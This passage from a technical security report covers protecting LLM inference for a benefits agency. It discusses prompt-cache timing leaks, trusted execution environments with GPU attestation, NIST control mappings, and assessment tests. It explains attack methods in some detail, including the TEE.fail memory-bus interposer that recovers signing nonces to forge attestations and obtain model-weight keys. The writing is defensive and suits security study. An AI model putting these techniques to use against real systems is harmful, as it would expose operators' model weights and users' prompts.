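Large providers could instead share the cache and delay the reply. This still reduces the GPU's work, but the user waits as long as if the prompt had been new. Yan and Zhang's method counts how many different continuations arrive after a sensitive beginning, and delays replies once the count passes a limit. This works against someone extracting a prompt word by word. However, it doesn't delay replies to the first few guesses, and a single guess may be enough to reveal whether anyone has asked about a particular claimant.

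Sun and Xiao delay every reply that uses a cached prompt from outside the user's sharing group. They measure the leak as an advantage ε, where an attacker who times one reply guesses correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2. The delay reduced ε from as high as 0.98 (99% correct guesses) to an estimated value of at most 0.07 (53.5%). One version of the defense kept 98.4% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, compared with 94.5% for sharing only within an account.

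The text of SC-4 covers this leak, since the cache is a shared resource and the transfer is unintended. Coverage is debatable, though, because NIST's discussion of the control excludes covert channels, "including storage and timing channels". An agency shouldn't rely on that exclusion, because a covert channel usually has a cooperating sender, and here the victim doesn't know about the leak.

SC-31, Covert Channel Analysis, fits better, though no baseline includes it. It requires an organization to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. A guess with advantage ε reveals at most ε bits, so Sun and Xiao's defense lowers that maximum from 0.98 to 0.07 bits per guess. NIST warns that removing timing channels completely usually slows a system significantly, but reducing this one seems to cause only a fairly small slowdown.

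### Confidential inference, step by step

None of these measures stops a provider that controls both hardware and software from reading inference data, a risk that *OpenPcc* (2026) describes. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It shields memory from the host's software, disables debugging features and can prove which code it is running.

With an Nvidia GPU, confidential inference typically works like this:

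1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory. The GPU starts in its confidential-computing mode.
2. The hardware computes hashes of the boot process, the operating system and the inference software. It signs them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, which produces an attestation. The GPU produces one of its own.
3. The agency's key service, or a separate verifier, checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
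4. If they match, the key service releases the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the protected machine can read it.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them over. The GPU decrypts them in its own memory.
6. The application checks the attestation too, agrees on a temporary key with the protected machine and sends the prompt encrypted under that key. The answer comes back the same way.

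Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which only the GPU can decrypt the data, and the host passes it along encrypted.

Steps 1 to 5 protect the weights, and step 6 protects the prompts. A provider can implement either without the other. Step 6 works only if nothing between the sender and the TEE needs to read the text. The benefits agency's gateway filters and logs every prompt, so the agency would have to run the gateway in a TEE as well or accept that its administrators can read prompts there. A TEE also doesn't protect against flaws in the approved software, so an attack like EchoLeak would still work inside one.

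Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both have a confidential-computing mode. The AI company Cohere runs models in a confidential virtual machine and uses Intel's verification service to check the attestation evidence, as its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* described the company's design as something it was still "researching and building".

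Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, runs on servers with Apple's own chips. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Apple designed the servers to keep no user data after they reply and to give its staff no way to log in. Outside researchers can inspect the published software, so users don't have to rely entirely on Apple's description of it.

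Confidential mode appears to slow large models only slightly. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran a chat system on an Nvidia H100 (a Hopper GPU) in this mode and found the added delay negligible for a model the size of Qwen-32B. This is plausible because much of the extra work is encrypting data sent to the GPU, and a prompt is only about 12 KB. Encrypting the agency's 140 GB of weights at 4 GB per second would take 35 seconds, but only when the server starts. The paper's result may not apply to a model spread across eight GPUs, because the GPUs also have to encrypt the partial results they exchange.

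### Attacks through the memory bus

A TEE's memory encryption is meant to stop someone who taps main memory from reading the data. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke this protection on current Intel and AMD servers. They used an interposer, a device that sits between the memory module and the motherboard and records the traffic between them. They built it from secondhand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the operating system to steer the right data into the monitored module.

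The weakness is that Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. To create a signature, the processor uses a secret random number k, a few bits at a time. Each group of bits selects an entry from a table in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the processor filled the table, then saw which entries it read back. That gave them k. In the standard elliptic-curve scheme, anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d from one signature (r, s) on a message with hash z:

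d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n),

where n is a fixed public number.

With this method they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then use the key to sign false attestations on any computer. In one test they passed Nvidia's attestation with a GPU in a different machine while an LLM application ran unprotected. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that Nvidia's scheme uses the processor's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. An attacker could use such a forgery against the benefits agency at step 4, where the key service would release the key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

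Two earlier attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extends the approach to DDR5.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to treat this as a flaw. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption of existing processors with a software update.

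Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that runs TEEs in its own locked data center, where an attacker needs to get past the guards as well as into the operating system. It is a bigger problem for a customer who rents a TEE to avoid having to trust the provider, because the provider's staff have physical access. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks with deep physical access among the remaining risks, along with hardware side channels and traffic patterns.

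Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from particular processors in known, secure locations. The benefits agency could do this easily by recording the identity of its server's processor on delivery and having the key service reject attestations from any other processor. An attestation key stolen from a machine elsewhere would then be useless. A cloud customer, however, must rely on the provider to confirm the processor's location.

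### What SL5 asks of accelerators

RAND's report on model weights strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, and requires that the TEE resist physical attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise such resistance for their current products.

Thiergart and colleagues turn the recommendation into specific requirements, mostly for the accelerator itself. Blackwell depends on the processor's TEE to verify code and isolate memory, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection can also get past the GPU's, as TEE.fail shows.

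| Control | What the SL5 Standard requires of the accelerator |
|---|---|
| SC-49, Hardware-Enforced Separation and Policy Enforcement | It blocks the host from memory that holds sensitive data, and the host can't override this |
| SC-28(3), Cryptographic Keys | It stores its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host can't access |
| SI-7(10) and SI-7(15), on firmware and code | It runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer and workloads signed with an approved key |
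| SR-9, Tamper Resistance and Detection | It protects its compute cores and memory, where data is unencrypted, and may erase data if someone opens it |

Buyers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example by trying to load unsigned firmware.

Even if all code is signed, a compromised host might run approved operations in an order that leaks data. One proposed remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also removes the need to trust the processor. Another proposed remedy is to merge operations into larger units and check that no combination leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such methods will work for training and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

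### Certificates and credit in an assessment

A FIPS 140-3 certificate for the server's TLS library doesn't cover the processor's memory encryption, the encrypted link to the GPU or the signing of attestations. Each uses separate cryptography, and whether it is validated can differ between chip generations and firmware versions. The agency should ask the vendor for a certificate number for each and look it up in NIST's database. Intel's memory encryption uses AES-XTS, which NIST approved for storage devices, and that approval may not cover main memory.

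A missing validation certificate for memory encryption isn't necessarily a failure, because no SC control in the moderate baseline requires encrypted memory. It is a failure if the agency's security plan lists memory encryption as a cryptographic use under SC-13 and specifies validated modules for all such uses.

An assessor can accept attestation as evidence for several SC controls, although none of them mentions it. FedRAMP's current guidance on the SC family covers only SC-7 and SC-13, so assessors of cloud services have to use their own judgment.

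| Control | What a TEE with attestation contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SC-39 and SC-39(1) | Hardware keeps the host's software out of the inference server's memory | Programs inside the same TEE still need ordinary isolation |
| SC-4 | The host can't read leftovers in protected memory | Users of the same inference server may still share a prompt cache |
| SC-12 and SC-28(3) | The key service releases keys only to approved software | A forged attestation also gets the keys |
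| SC-49 | The inference software is in a separate, hardware-enforced domain | On Blackwell, the separation depends on the host's processor |

Of these controls, the moderate baseline includes only SC-4, SC-12 and SC-39, and the agency can meet all three without a TEE. Attestation fits best under two controls outside the SC family, SI-7 (integrity) and IA-3 (device identification). IA-3 has an enhancement called Device Attestation.

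A TEE does not count toward SC-8(1) or SC-28(1) for data on ordinary networks and disks, which still needs its own encryption. The assessor should also see the key service refuse a request. One test is to change a single file in the inference software, restart the server and confirm that the key doesn't arrive. Another is to present a valid attestation from a machine the agency never enrolled.
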